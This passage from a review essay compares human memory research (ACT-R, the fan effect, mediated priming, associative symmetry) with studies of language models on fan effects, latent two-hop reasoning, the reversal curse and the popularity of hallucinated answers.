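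Kinney argues that the prompt merely makes explicit a network that already exists in the model's weights, but the results don't require such a network. A model that has learned that lions and tigers are both cats can report the relation when asked, whether it stores the information as a link, as overlapping vectors or in some other form. Abramski and colleagues ran the spreading in a separate program, and Kinney also calculated the path lengths outside the model.

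Meghdadi and colleagues explicitly divide the work the same way, taking the strength of association between words from language-model embeddings and leaving retrieval to ACT-R. Their simulation matched human response times best when it reduced the activation from primes with many associates, as the fan effect predicts. This supports ACT-R as a theory of human cognition and shows that language models contain useful information about which words people associate. To find out whether a language model itself searches a network of associations, researchers would have to weaken a particular association inside the model and check whether priming changes only for the words that depend on it.

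## Does knowing many facts about one thing make recall worse?

Associations can also interfere with each other. According to ACT-R, the word "lawyer" should help a person less in recalling a fact about a lawyer when they know several such facts. Psychologists call the resulting slowdown in recall the fan effect. They have studied it in people since 1974, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in language models.

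### The fan effect in people

*Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes the original experiment. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared one, two or three times. They practised with questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" until they could recall everything. They then saw test sentences and decided as quickly as possible whether they had studied each one. The targets were sentences they had studied. The foils paired a studied person with a studied place in a new combination, so nobody could reject a foil just for containing an unfamiliar word.

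The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) gives the average response times. Each cell below shows the time in seconds for targets, then for foils.

| Facts about the place | One fact about the person | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.111 / 1.197 | 1.174 / 1.221 | 1.222 / 1.264 |
| Two | 1.167 / 1.250 | 1.198 / 1.356 | 1.222 / 1.291 |
| Three | 1.153 / 1.262 | 1.233 / 1.471 | 1.357 / 1.465 |

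People took about a quarter of a second longer to respond when they had learned three facts each about the person and the place instead of one, for both targets and foils. Errors were rare, and people usually corrected themselves as soon as they had pressed the wrong key, so they still knew the facts and only took longer to recall them.

To explain the slow rejections, Anderson proposed that people wait for activation from the two words to meet at a stored fact, and answer "no" if this hasn't happened after a certain time. They have to wait longer when the words have a large fan, or they would reject true facts that are slow to become active.

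A shared concept can also make two separate facts seem connected. In an experiment by King and Anderson, people learned "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", then judged whether "touched" and "lawyer" came from the same sentence. They were slower and made more errors than when the words came from two sentences with no person in common, apparently because activation from both words met at "doctor".

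The evidence is less clear on whether a large fan reduces accuracy when people have plenty of time. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Schneider and Anderson in which fan slowed people down but didn't change the accuracy they eventually reached. Final accuracy did fall in an older experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, in which people studied the pairs only briefly. *Similarity comes at a cost* reports a fan effect even for concepts that go together in ordinary language, but lower accuracy at a fan of 4 in only one of two experiments.

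The slowdown may depend on each fact's share of the practice rather than on the number of facts. Anderson had people study two facts about a lawyer three times each, and four facts about a farmer, one of them three times and the others once each. The farmer has twice the fan (the number of facts studied about him), but the fact studied three times makes up half of the practice for the farmer, just as each fact does for the lawyer. In comparisons like this, fan made little or no difference to speed. Frequency had a large effect when fan was the same.

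In unpublished experiments, Anderson also found that relative frequency mattered more than absolute frequency. People were slower to recognise a fact they had studied four times if they had studied the other fact about the same person eight times instead of twice. These results support the frequency-weighted version of associative strength over the version that only counts facts.

### Crowded places and experts

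In 1991, Gabriel Radvansky and Rose Zacks found a fan effect when one object was in several places, but not when several objects were in one place. They proposed that people remember facts by building mental models of situations. A hotel can hold a potted plant and many other objects, so a person needs only one model for all of them. If the plant is in three buildings, the person needs three models, which take longer to search.

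Anderson and Lynne Reder explained the difference within ACT-R. In the activation equation, the attention on a cue multiplies its associative strength, so fan matters more for the cue that gets more attention. Radvansky replied to this account in *The Fan Effect* (1999). A later experiment had participants focus on either the people or the places while they studied. Fan had a larger effect for whichever they had focused on, which favours the ACT-R explanation. This result doesn't prove that attention caused the original difference, because Radvansky and Zacks hadn't told their participants what to focus on.

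Smith, Adams and Schorr raised a more basic objection in 1978. If every added fact slows retrieval, experts should be the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. In their experiment, people learned that Marty produced a sour note and realised his seam was split. Learning an unrelated third fact, that Marty painted a barn, slowed recognition of the first two, but learning instead that he played the damaged bagpipes did not, presumably because it tied the facts into one story.

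*Experience Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Reder, Paynter and colleagues, 2007) argues that people in this experiment often didn't need to retrieve a specific fact. They could answer correctly by judging whether a sentence fitted the story, because the foils didn't. When Reder and Anderson used foils that did fit the story, the fan effect returned. Reder and Ross then asked people only whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied, and they answered faster the more relevant facts they had studied. Knowing more about a subject therefore slows the search for one particular fact but helps people judge what is plausible. The results of testing a language model could also depend on whether plausible guesses are enough to pass.

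### Is the robin on the list?

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, looked for the effect in six models: RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and SOLAR. Each prompt listed members of a category, such as birds, and ended with an unfinished sentence like "According to the list, robin is". The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to "present" and "absent" as the next word. To keep quirks of one set of weights from driving the results, they made 50 slightly altered versions of each model and took the median probability.

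Their first experiment tested what the models had learned in training. The researchers used human ratings of typicality as a stand-in for the number of facts a model had read about something, such as robins. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Earlier work with COBWEB, a computer model of how categories form, had suggested that fan effects are a special case of typicality effects, because typical items share more features with other items and are easier to confuse with them. If so, a language model's confidence in the right answer should be lower when the answer concerns a typical bird.

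They tested around 60 items in each of ten categories, put a random half of each category on the list, and repeated this ten times. Only Mistral and SOLAR clearly showed the predicted pattern, and only for items missing from the list. They gave "absent" a lower probability when the missing item was more typical of its category. For items on the list, Mistral gave typical ones a higher probability of "present", the opposite of a fan effect, and SOLAR showed no consistent pattern. The two models aren't independent evidence, since SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral.

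Roberts and colleagues suggest that the model can find an item that is on the list, which leaves little uncertainty for fan to affect. They compare this to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is certain that it is there, but someone who doesn't may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than a strange one. The explanation is plausible, but fan made people in Anderson's experiment slower both to recognise targets and to reject foils, whereas Mistral and SOLAR reproduced only the effect on foils.

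Typicality is also a poor proxy for the number of facts learned in training. A robin resembles more of the other birds listed in the prompt than a penguin does, so a model might confuse it with one of them regardless of how many facts about robins it had learned.

Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by recreating Anderson's sentences with occupations and places. They tested only Mistral and SOLAR. For pairs that were not on the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability as the person's fan rose. The place's fan had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs that were on the list, fan had no significant effect.

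The researchers compare the difference between people and places to the one that Radvansky and Zacks found, but Radvansky and Zacks studied objects. In Anderson's experiment, which the researchers were repeating with models, both fans slowed participants down, by 123 milliseconds for the person and 79 for the place. Some of the absent pairs included a person or place that appeared nowhere on the list, which the researchers counted as a fan of zero. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between new and familiar words rather than a fan effect.

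The way Roberts and colleagues filtered their data adds further doubt. They left low probabilities out of the correlations, treating them as noise, and chose the cut-offs after looking at the results. For absent items, the cut-off was 0.35 for Mistral and 0.2 for SOLAR in the first experiment, then 0.3 and 0.45 in the second. They wanted to keep only correct answers, as Anderson had done, but a cut-off of 0.2 doesn't ensure this, because a model that gives "absent" a probability of 0.25 may give "present" 0.7.

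Dropping low values usually weakens a trend, so the filtering may not have created the effect. But it removes the cases where the model was most wrong, which matter most for judging whether fan harms recall. Correlations at several cut-offs would have shown how much the result depends on the cut-off chosen.

Using probability instead of response time also changes what the experiment measures. If the probability of "absent" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the model's most likely answer stays the same. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be too weak to cause mistakes.

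### Fans of up to twenty

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 32 sentences like Anderson's, then asked yes-or-no questions about the 32 studied pairs and 32 foils. The model made more mistakes when each person and place appeared twice in the list than when each appeared once. Accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.915, or from about one error in every two tests to between five and six errors per test.

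To compare the model with people, they used d′, a measure of how well someone can tell targets from foils:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of targets judged old, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of foils judged old. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone who is more inclined to say "old" will have more hits and more false alarms, but d′ can stay the same. GPT-4.1's d′ was about 4.1 with a fan of one and 3.1 with a fan of two. The estimates for the people in Wickelgren and Corbett's experiment are 3.92 and 2.45. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were less accurate but showed a similar decline, although the researchers ran each condition only once for these models.

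Their larger experiment shows where the errors come from. They invented names for objects and places so that GPT-4.1 could have no earlier associations with them. The fans were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20. Each of the five runs used new names and tested 980 studied pairs and 980 foils in random order, for a total of 9,800 questions.

GPT-4.1 still recognized the facts it had read as the fan rose from 1 to 20, and its hit rate changed only from 0.970 to 0.988. But it became worse at rejecting facts it hadn't read about the same things. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.169 to 0.525, so it wrongly accepted more than half of the foils made from the most connected words.

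The two human experiments that Cao and colleagues use for comparison also show more false alarms as fan grows, but they disagree about hits.

| | Fan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 0.970 to 0.988 | 0.169 to 0.525 |
| People, Reder and Ross (1983) | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 0.09 to 0.22 |
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) | 1 to 2 | 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

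The model's log odds of "old" against "new" show the same pattern in more detail. For foils, the average rose from −4.7 at a fan of 1 to about 0 at a fan of 20, where the model has no preference. For targets, it also rose, from 6.6 to 8.3. If a large fan weakened the links to studied facts, as ACT-R's equation implies, the score for targets should have fallen.

Scores rose for both targets and foils, so part of the change is a greater tendency to say "old". The rest is a real loss of discrimination, because the average gap between them shrank from 11.3 to 8.3. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.8 at a fan of 1 and 2.2 at a fan of 20, but d′ didn't fall steadily in between. Neither did a version of d′ that allows for the greater spread of the foils' scores. False alarms also hardly changed between a fan of 1 and a fan of 2, although that step lowered accuracy in the short lists.

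The model also got worse over the course of a run, for reasons other than fan. All the questions in a run belonged to one continuous conversation, so later questions followed a much longer text. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 12.7% of the foils in the first group of 280 questions and 64.9% in the last, and its hits also became slightly more frequent. Random ordering keeps this from distorting the comparison between fans. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer text from the effect of more earlier questions, many of which were foils that put the same names together in wrong combinations.

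This design also confounds fan with repetition, since an object with a fan of 20 appears in 20 studied sentences and an object with a fan of 1 appears in only one. The model may accept foils because it has read the two words so often, regardless of how many different facts it has read. Repeating the only fact about a fan-1 object 20 times would separate the two explanations. The short lists repeated only a single fact, and this made no significant difference to the other facts.

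The highest fans also appear to leave too few unstudied pairs to use as foils. Twenty objects and twenty places can form only 400 pairs, and the fan-20 condition has 400 studied pairs. If both words in a pair always come from the same condition, as the description suggests, no pairs are left for foils. At a fan of 12, only 160 are left for 240 foils. Some foils must therefore have mixed words from different conditions or appeared more than once, which makes their fan harder to interpret. False alarms begin to rise at a fan of 3, where enough unstudied pairs remain, so this problem casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

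### Finding an item and reading it

In a transformer, a fan effect could come from attention. If 20 sentences in the prompt mention the same object, a head that attends to the object's name has to divide its attention among them, much as an ACT-R cue divides its activation. Alternatively, the head might attend to the right sentence while information from the others still interferes with the answer.

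Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested a similar pair of explanations on another task, the N-back, in which a person or model reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The letters most easily mistaken for matches are lures, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong distance. A lure resembles a recombined foil because its letter is familiar but appeared in the wrong position.

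Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The typical d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the models typically accepted 79% of lures from neighbouring positions, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads had usually attended to the right letter, and had attended elsewhere in only 7–16% of cases, depending on N. When a model wrongly treated a lure as a match, the heads nearly always gave more attention to a neighbouring position than to the correct one. Gong points out that heads should do this if they attend to the matching letter, since on these trials that letter is in the lure position. The model then has to account for the letter being in the wrong position.

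The model had the information to reject the lures. With N at 2, a simple classifier reading the model's internal vectors recognised 95% of the lures that the model had accepted as matches. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so Gong also intervened on the model directly. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised d′ by only about 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters stood in the other positions raised d′ by a median of 0.60, with improvements in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N. It reduced the false-alarm rate from between 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.1 and hardly changed the hit rate.

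This suggests that the models usually retrieve the right item, but other items interfere with the decision. It fits Cao and colleagues' finding that false alarms rise while hits stay high. But N-back involves the positions of letters and has no equivalent of fan, and Gong's largest model is probably much smaller than GPT-4.1. Removing the interference also required knowing the right position in advance, so it works only as an experiment. Applying the same two interventions to lists of facts would show whether divided attention or interference causes the fan effect.

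### Why famous subjects are easier

These experiments all concern items in the prompt, even where Roberts and colleagues used typicality to represent what a model had learned in training. No published experiment appears to vary how many facts a model learns about each entity while keeping the frequency of each fact the same. Lu and Zhang's invented biographies come close, but they give six facts about every person.

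Without such an experiment, the main evidence comes from famous subjects, and it seems to contradict the fan effect. There is far more to know about France than about a small village, yet models answer questions about popular subjects better. People also do better with famous subjects. In one of Anderson's experiments from the 1970s, people took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh. Later studies with better controls found the same result.

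ACT-R can explain this because facts about famous subjects also come up more often. Suppose a question has two cues, the subject and the relation, and half of the attention goes to each. If all uses have similar ages, the activation of a fact depends on how often it has come up (n) and on the subject's fan (f):

A = ln n − 0.5 ln f + constant

If a famous country has 100 times as many facts as an obscure one, its larger fan lowers the activation of each fact by 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.3 units. A fact about the famous country then has to come up 10 times as often as one about the obscure country to be equally easy to recall, because ln(10) is also 2.3. In general, a fact's frequency has to grow with the square root of the fan to keep recall equally easy.

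Now suppose the famous country gets 1,000 times as many mentions. If writers spread these evenly over its facts, each fact comes up 10 times as often, and the two effects cancel exactly. But writers mention the capital of France far more often than the length of its canals. France's capital should therefore be easier to recall than an obscure country's, while a minor fact about France could be harder to recall than an equally common fact about the obscure country. Trivia questions are mostly about well-known facts, so models can do well on famous subjects even if fan makes recall somewhat worse.

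Practice may also change the subject itself. Anderson tested people on the same sentences for five weeks, until they had seen each one 600 times. Response times for low-fan and high-fan sentences approached the same limit of 0.36 seconds, so with enough practice the fan effect should disappear. Anderson concluded that a familiar concept can send out more activation in total. The model of memory that Reder and colleagues describe includes this idea:

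activation sent to a fact = (activation of the concept) × (strength of this link) / (total strength of all the concept's links)

If a concept divides its activation equally among its facts, one with an activation of 1 and two facts sends 0.5 to each. A more familiar concept with an activation of 5 and eight facts sends more to each, about 0.63. ACT-R's standard equation doesn't allow for this, because the attention on a cue in it doesn't depend on how familiar the cue is.

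Familiarity still has drawbacks in this model. When people decide whether a word was on a list they studied, they recognise fewer of the common words than of the rare ones, and they wrongly accept common words that weren't on the list more often than rare ones. Reder and colleagues explain the missed words by the many other links that common words have, and the false alarms by their greater familiarity. GPT-4.1 made more false alarms as fan increased, but not more misses.

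To find out whether fan affects what models learn in training, we would need to compare equally common facts about subjects with different numbers of facts. The rarest facts in Kandpal and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison. For these facts, the frequency of the subject made no difference to accuracy. If a large fan did much harm, models should have been less accurate on famous subjects. However, models answer few questions about such rare facts correctly, so accuracy had little room to fall.

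*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* gives stronger evidence against a simple fan effect, because its models learned new facts more readily about entities that were already common in their training data. Such entities usually have many facts already, so a simple fan effect would make new ones harder to learn. The result fits better with the idea that a familiar concept can send out more activation, although the study did not separate how often an entity appeared from how many different facts the model knew about it.

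## Can recall pass through an intermediate fact, or run in reverse?

In most of the questions so far, the cue and the answer belonged to the same fact. In the original theory of spreading activation, activation also spreads to concepts two or three links away. Links can also have a direction, so a model that recalls Paris when given France may not be able to do the reverse.

### From "lion" to "stripes"

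Lions don't have stripes, but both "lion" and "stripes" have links to "tiger". If activation crosses two links, reading "lion" should make "stripes" slightly easier to recognise, an effect called mediated priming.

David Balota and Robert Lorch found this effect in 1986 when they asked people to read words aloud. People were about 17 milliseconds faster after a mediated prime than after an unrelated one, compared with 26 milliseconds after a directly related prime. The effect disappeared when people had to decide whether the target was a real word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested a possible reason. People may check whether the two words are related and lean towards "not a word" when they see no relation, which would hide any benefit from "lion". Mediated priming appeared when McNamara and Altarriba left directly related pairs off the list,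 and when they used a task that discouraged checking. In one experiment it was 10 milliseconds, compared with 24 for direct priming. McNamara later found about 10 milliseconds of priming even from "mane" to "stripes", which are three links apart.

A weak direct relation between the words could also explain effects this small. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued in 1992 that mediated pairs have such a relation, but that it is too weak to show up when people list associated words. They picked pairs such as "deer" and "grain", which have no obvious word linking them, and found as much priming as in mediated pairs. But in 1998, Hayes and Bissett taught people made-up words and found priming between two that had never appeared together but had each appeared with a third. That rules out an older direct relation, although people may have worked out the connection during training.

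Kumar, Balota and Steyvers (2019), in *Distant Concept Connectivity in Network-Based and Spatial Word Representations*, showed people a prime for 120 milliseconds and then a target that gradually emerged from behind a mask. The farther the target was from the prime in a network of word associations, the longer people took to identify it. However, similarity between word vectors, which contain no links, predicted the same trend. Priming seems to extend beyond direct associates, but overlapping representations could explain this as well as links can.

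### Two-step questions

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, and then from him to his mother, Lula. Researchers call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity in this example. If the model must answer immediately, it has to take both steps internally.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether Llama 2 models activate the bridge entity, in this case the singer Stevie Wonder. They took the model's vector at the end of the song title, converted it into scores for words, and recorded the score for the singer's name. In about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, the score was higher when the prompt named the right song than when it named another, such as "Thriller". They then altered the vector to raise the score further. In 60% of cases,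 this brought the model's predictions closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

Both steps worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This is roughly the rate we would expect if the two steps succeeded independently (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Results varied widely by question type, and both steps worked more than 80% of the time for up to 23% of the types. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

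These results support half of the theory's prediction about chains. The models partly activated a name that was not in the prompt, but this activation often had little effect on the final answer.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a single case in more detail. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented Texas, which the prompt didn't mention. When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, but the researchers also found a path that led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

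Such shortcuts raise the same problem for models that McKoon and Ratcliff raised for people. When asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model could answer "Yoko Ono" just because the song and her name often appear together. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) therefore removed any question that the model still answered correctly with part of the chain missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

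*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that without shortcuts, the best models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, succeeded on only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions. Yet both succeeded more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, and about 6% of the time when it was a year. Distance can't explain this difference, because both kinds of question involve two links. Countries may have stronger links to the facts being asked about, or models may identify them in earlier layers, which leaves more layers for the second step.

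### Running out of layers

Biran and colleagues looked for the layer at which each step happens. They moved a vector from the two-step question into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, went on to answer correctly, "John Lennon" first became readable at the end of "Imagine" around layer 9, on average. The final answer became readable at the last token around layer 14.

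They also examined questions the model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. The bridge entity was readable just as often in these cases (46%), but it first appeared around layer 12. This delay matters because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the weights that lead from Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layer 10, identifying Lennon in layer 12 is too late to use them. The delay can't be the whole explanation, though, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed than when it succeeded.

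To test the idea directly, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and reran the question with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers up to 496 combinations, so some corrections may be due to chance. The result still suggests that many failures happen because the model has the facts but can't use them in the right order.

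A fixed number of layers limits recall differently from activation that weakens along links. If each link passes on half of the activation it receives, a concept three links away gets an eighth of the original amount. If practice strengthens the links so that each passes on 90%, the same concept gets 73%. Stronger links therefore let activation travel further, and even a distant concept receives a little.

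In a transformer, even a strong signal can arrive too late to retrieve the next fact, because the layer that stores that fact may have already run. If each fact were stored at one random depth, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three facts a sixth of the time and four facts only one time in 24. Strengthening the facts wouldn't change these odds unless it also stored them in other layers. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often reach the same fact by more than one path, so real models probably do better than this.

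### Facts that don't connect

Recall through an intermediate fact faces obstacles besides layer order. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about married couples. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such chains, the training also included the two-step question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on another 243 chains, with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

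The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was also hardly more probable than a city taken from another question. This is harder for the theory to explain than a low score, because even a little activation crossing both links should have given the right city some advantage.

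Balesni and colleagues then trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, so that the facts would be in the right order. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that order was not the only problem.

Models could combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

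The linear associative memory described earlier suggests one explanation. In a semantic network, Hay is a single node, so activation that arrives there can continue to Showing. In the associative memory, the first lookup returns v_Hay, the vector for Hay as an answer, while the second fact is stored under k_Hay, the vector for Hay as a subject. Feeding the result of the first lookup back into the memory gives

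W v_Hay = v_Showing (k_Hay · v_Hay) + crosstalk

If the two vectors for Hay are perpendicular, the product in brackets is zero and Showing receives nothing, however well the model has learned both facts. Ordinary training may make the two vectors more alike for a familiar entity such as Python. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit earlier findings, cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity even when the model has correctly retrieved it.

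Two-step recall from the prompt isn't reliable either. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to guess when the prompt also contains irrelevant premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on the task also guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

*Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on what may be the simplest possible form of recall through an intermediate fact. Each prompt lists three people's birth years and, for three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest models, trained on a trillion tokens, showed early signs of beating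 that rate, but most of their advantage vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The result doesn't show what the leading commercial models can do, because they are far more capable than these research models.

### Writing out the steps

Models do much better when they can write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before they answer. Lennon's name is then part of the text, and the model processes it from the first layer onwards, so it can retrieve the fact about Yoko Ono from a layer it had already passed. The name is also now an ordinary word in the input, as it usually is when Lennon is the subject of a fact.

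When a model writes out its steps, the length of the chain depends on how much it can write rather than how many layers it has. Internal steps would still be useful, because a model that could take two steps for each one it wrote could, in principle, follow a chain twice as long with the same amount of text. The intermediate steps may not have to be full sentences. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes training models to use intermediate "thinking states", which came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions and took less time.

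### Recalling pairs backwards

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people who learn a pair of words store one two-way association or two separate one-way links. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), Michael Kahana had 15 students study random pairs such as "journey–worship". They recalled the second word 56.9% of the time when given the first, and the first word 56.5% of the time when given the second.

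Two separate links could produce these averages if they were equally strong overall. Kahana therefore tested each pair twice, because with independent links a student who recalled a pair in one direction might easily fail in the other. The correlation between the two tests was 0.97 when they ran in opposite directions, almost as high as the 0.99 when they ran in the same direction, so the students seemed to store each pair as a unit.

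In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested people on the same word pairs up to eight times, switching direction each time. Recall of unrelated pairs improved with every test, but for related pairs such as "hunter" and "forest", practice in one direction helped only later tests in that direction. This suggests that related words have a separate link in each direction.

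Most facts connect things related in meaning, so Popov's related pairs are probably the better comparison for a language model. A model also reads text in sequence, and people recall sequences more easily forward than backward. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found this advantage in longer lists and even in groups of three words.

### The reversal curse

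In language models the asymmetry can be much larger. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named it the reversal curse in 2023. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts that always appeared in one order. When asked in reverse, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

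ACT-R predicts the opposite for Tom Cruise and his mother. Under the fan formula, Mary Lee Pfeiffer should be the better cue, because far fewer facts compete for her activation. The frequency-weighted formula gives the link the same strength in both directions:

P(i|j) / P(i) = P(i and j) / [P(i) P(j)] = P(j|i) / P(j)

Then only the base levels differ. Tom Cruise's is much higher than his mother's, so his name should be easier to recall.

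Newer models show a smaller gap between direct and reverse recall on WikiProfile, the set of Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used to separate storage from recall. A direct question asks for the name that comes second in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The gap may be smaller partly because the test is less strict. Other web pages probably state many of the same facts in the opposite order, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of their invented facts.

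When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse versions were no harder than the direct ones, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. Multiple choice doesn't show this, however, because a model can answer a reverse question using only the forward link. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the question.

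The same strategy may explain why thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. A model that thinks before answering could list Manchester bands and check where each one started, although the study didn't test whether models do this.

### Do one-way links rescue the theory?

A spreading-activation theory could give each link a separate strength in each direction. Kahana describes memory models that do this, and in the notation used earlier for associative memories, the stored matrix becomes

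W = Σ_i (γ_f v_i k_i^T + γ_b k_i v_i^T)

where γ_f and γ_b are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Without the second term, the memory can only recall forwards. Kahana's students behaved as if the two strengths were equal for each pair, while Berglund's models behaved as if γ_b were zero.

Choosing γ_b to match the reversal curse describes the curse without explaining it. An explanation needs an independent reason for the link strengths, and the way models learn provides one. Reading "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. If each link gains strength only from text in its own order, the theory correctly predicts that the invented facts would fail in reverse. It also predicts that the gap for any real fact should shrink as the opposite order becomes more common in the training text, which researchers could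 check by counting how often each order appears.

This repair makes the theory less like ACT-R, in which either concept can activate the whole fact. It also doesn't explain why two-step recall fails. The links from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing both pointed the right way, and the models had learned each perfectly, but they still couldn't get from Russ to Showing without writing "Hay".

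## Are hallucinated answers stronger associates than the right ones?

When a language model can't recall a fact, it often gives a fluent but false answer, called a hallucination. If models recall facts by spreading activation, then apart from noise, a false answer can be chosen over the right one only if it is more common in general or more closely tied to the cues in the question.

### How popular are the wrong answers?

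Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They used GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and five open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages that link to it, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

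Depending on the kind of question, about 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20–40% co-occurred with the subject more often. The table gives the ranges for the five open-weight models.

| Question | Wrong answer is more popular | Wrong answer co-occurs more with the subject | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 48–64% | 5–10% | 35–51% |
| Performer of a song | 44–60% | 9–16% | 39–54% |
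| Birthplace of a player | 69–79% | 33–47% | 16–25% |

The popularity figures are clearly above chance for birthplaces, but not for films or songs. A model that picked a director at random from the right answers to the other questions would name someone more popular than the right director about half the time. Chance is much lower for co-occurrence, because a random director will almost never share more articles with a film than its real director does. Even 5% therefore suggests that association causes some errors, such as naming a film's producer instead of its director.

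If the film's title is the only cue and gets all the attention, the frequency-weighted formula for associative strength makes a name's activation equal to the logarithm of its probability given the film. The name's own popularity cancels out, so the model should answer with the name that co-occurs most with the film. At most 16% of the open-weight models' errors about films and songs fit this prediction.

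Popularity can decide the answer only if the model hasn't learned a useful link from the subject. In that case the cue adds nothing, and the answer depends only on the candidates' base levels. This fits the basketball questions, since the open-weight models answered only 4–13% of them correctly. GPT-3.5, which answered 35% correctly, seems to have fallen back on a limited set of well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong directors and performers. The median wrong city had 186 links, compared with 75 for the median right answer to the same questions.

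The prediction fails badly for GPT-3.5's errors about films, where the median wrong director had 5 links and the median right one had 21. Random sampling is unlikely to explain these misses, since the models always chose their most probable next token. Poor measurement is a better explanation, because Ni and colleagues couldn't see the models' training text and Wikipedia is a rough substitute for it.

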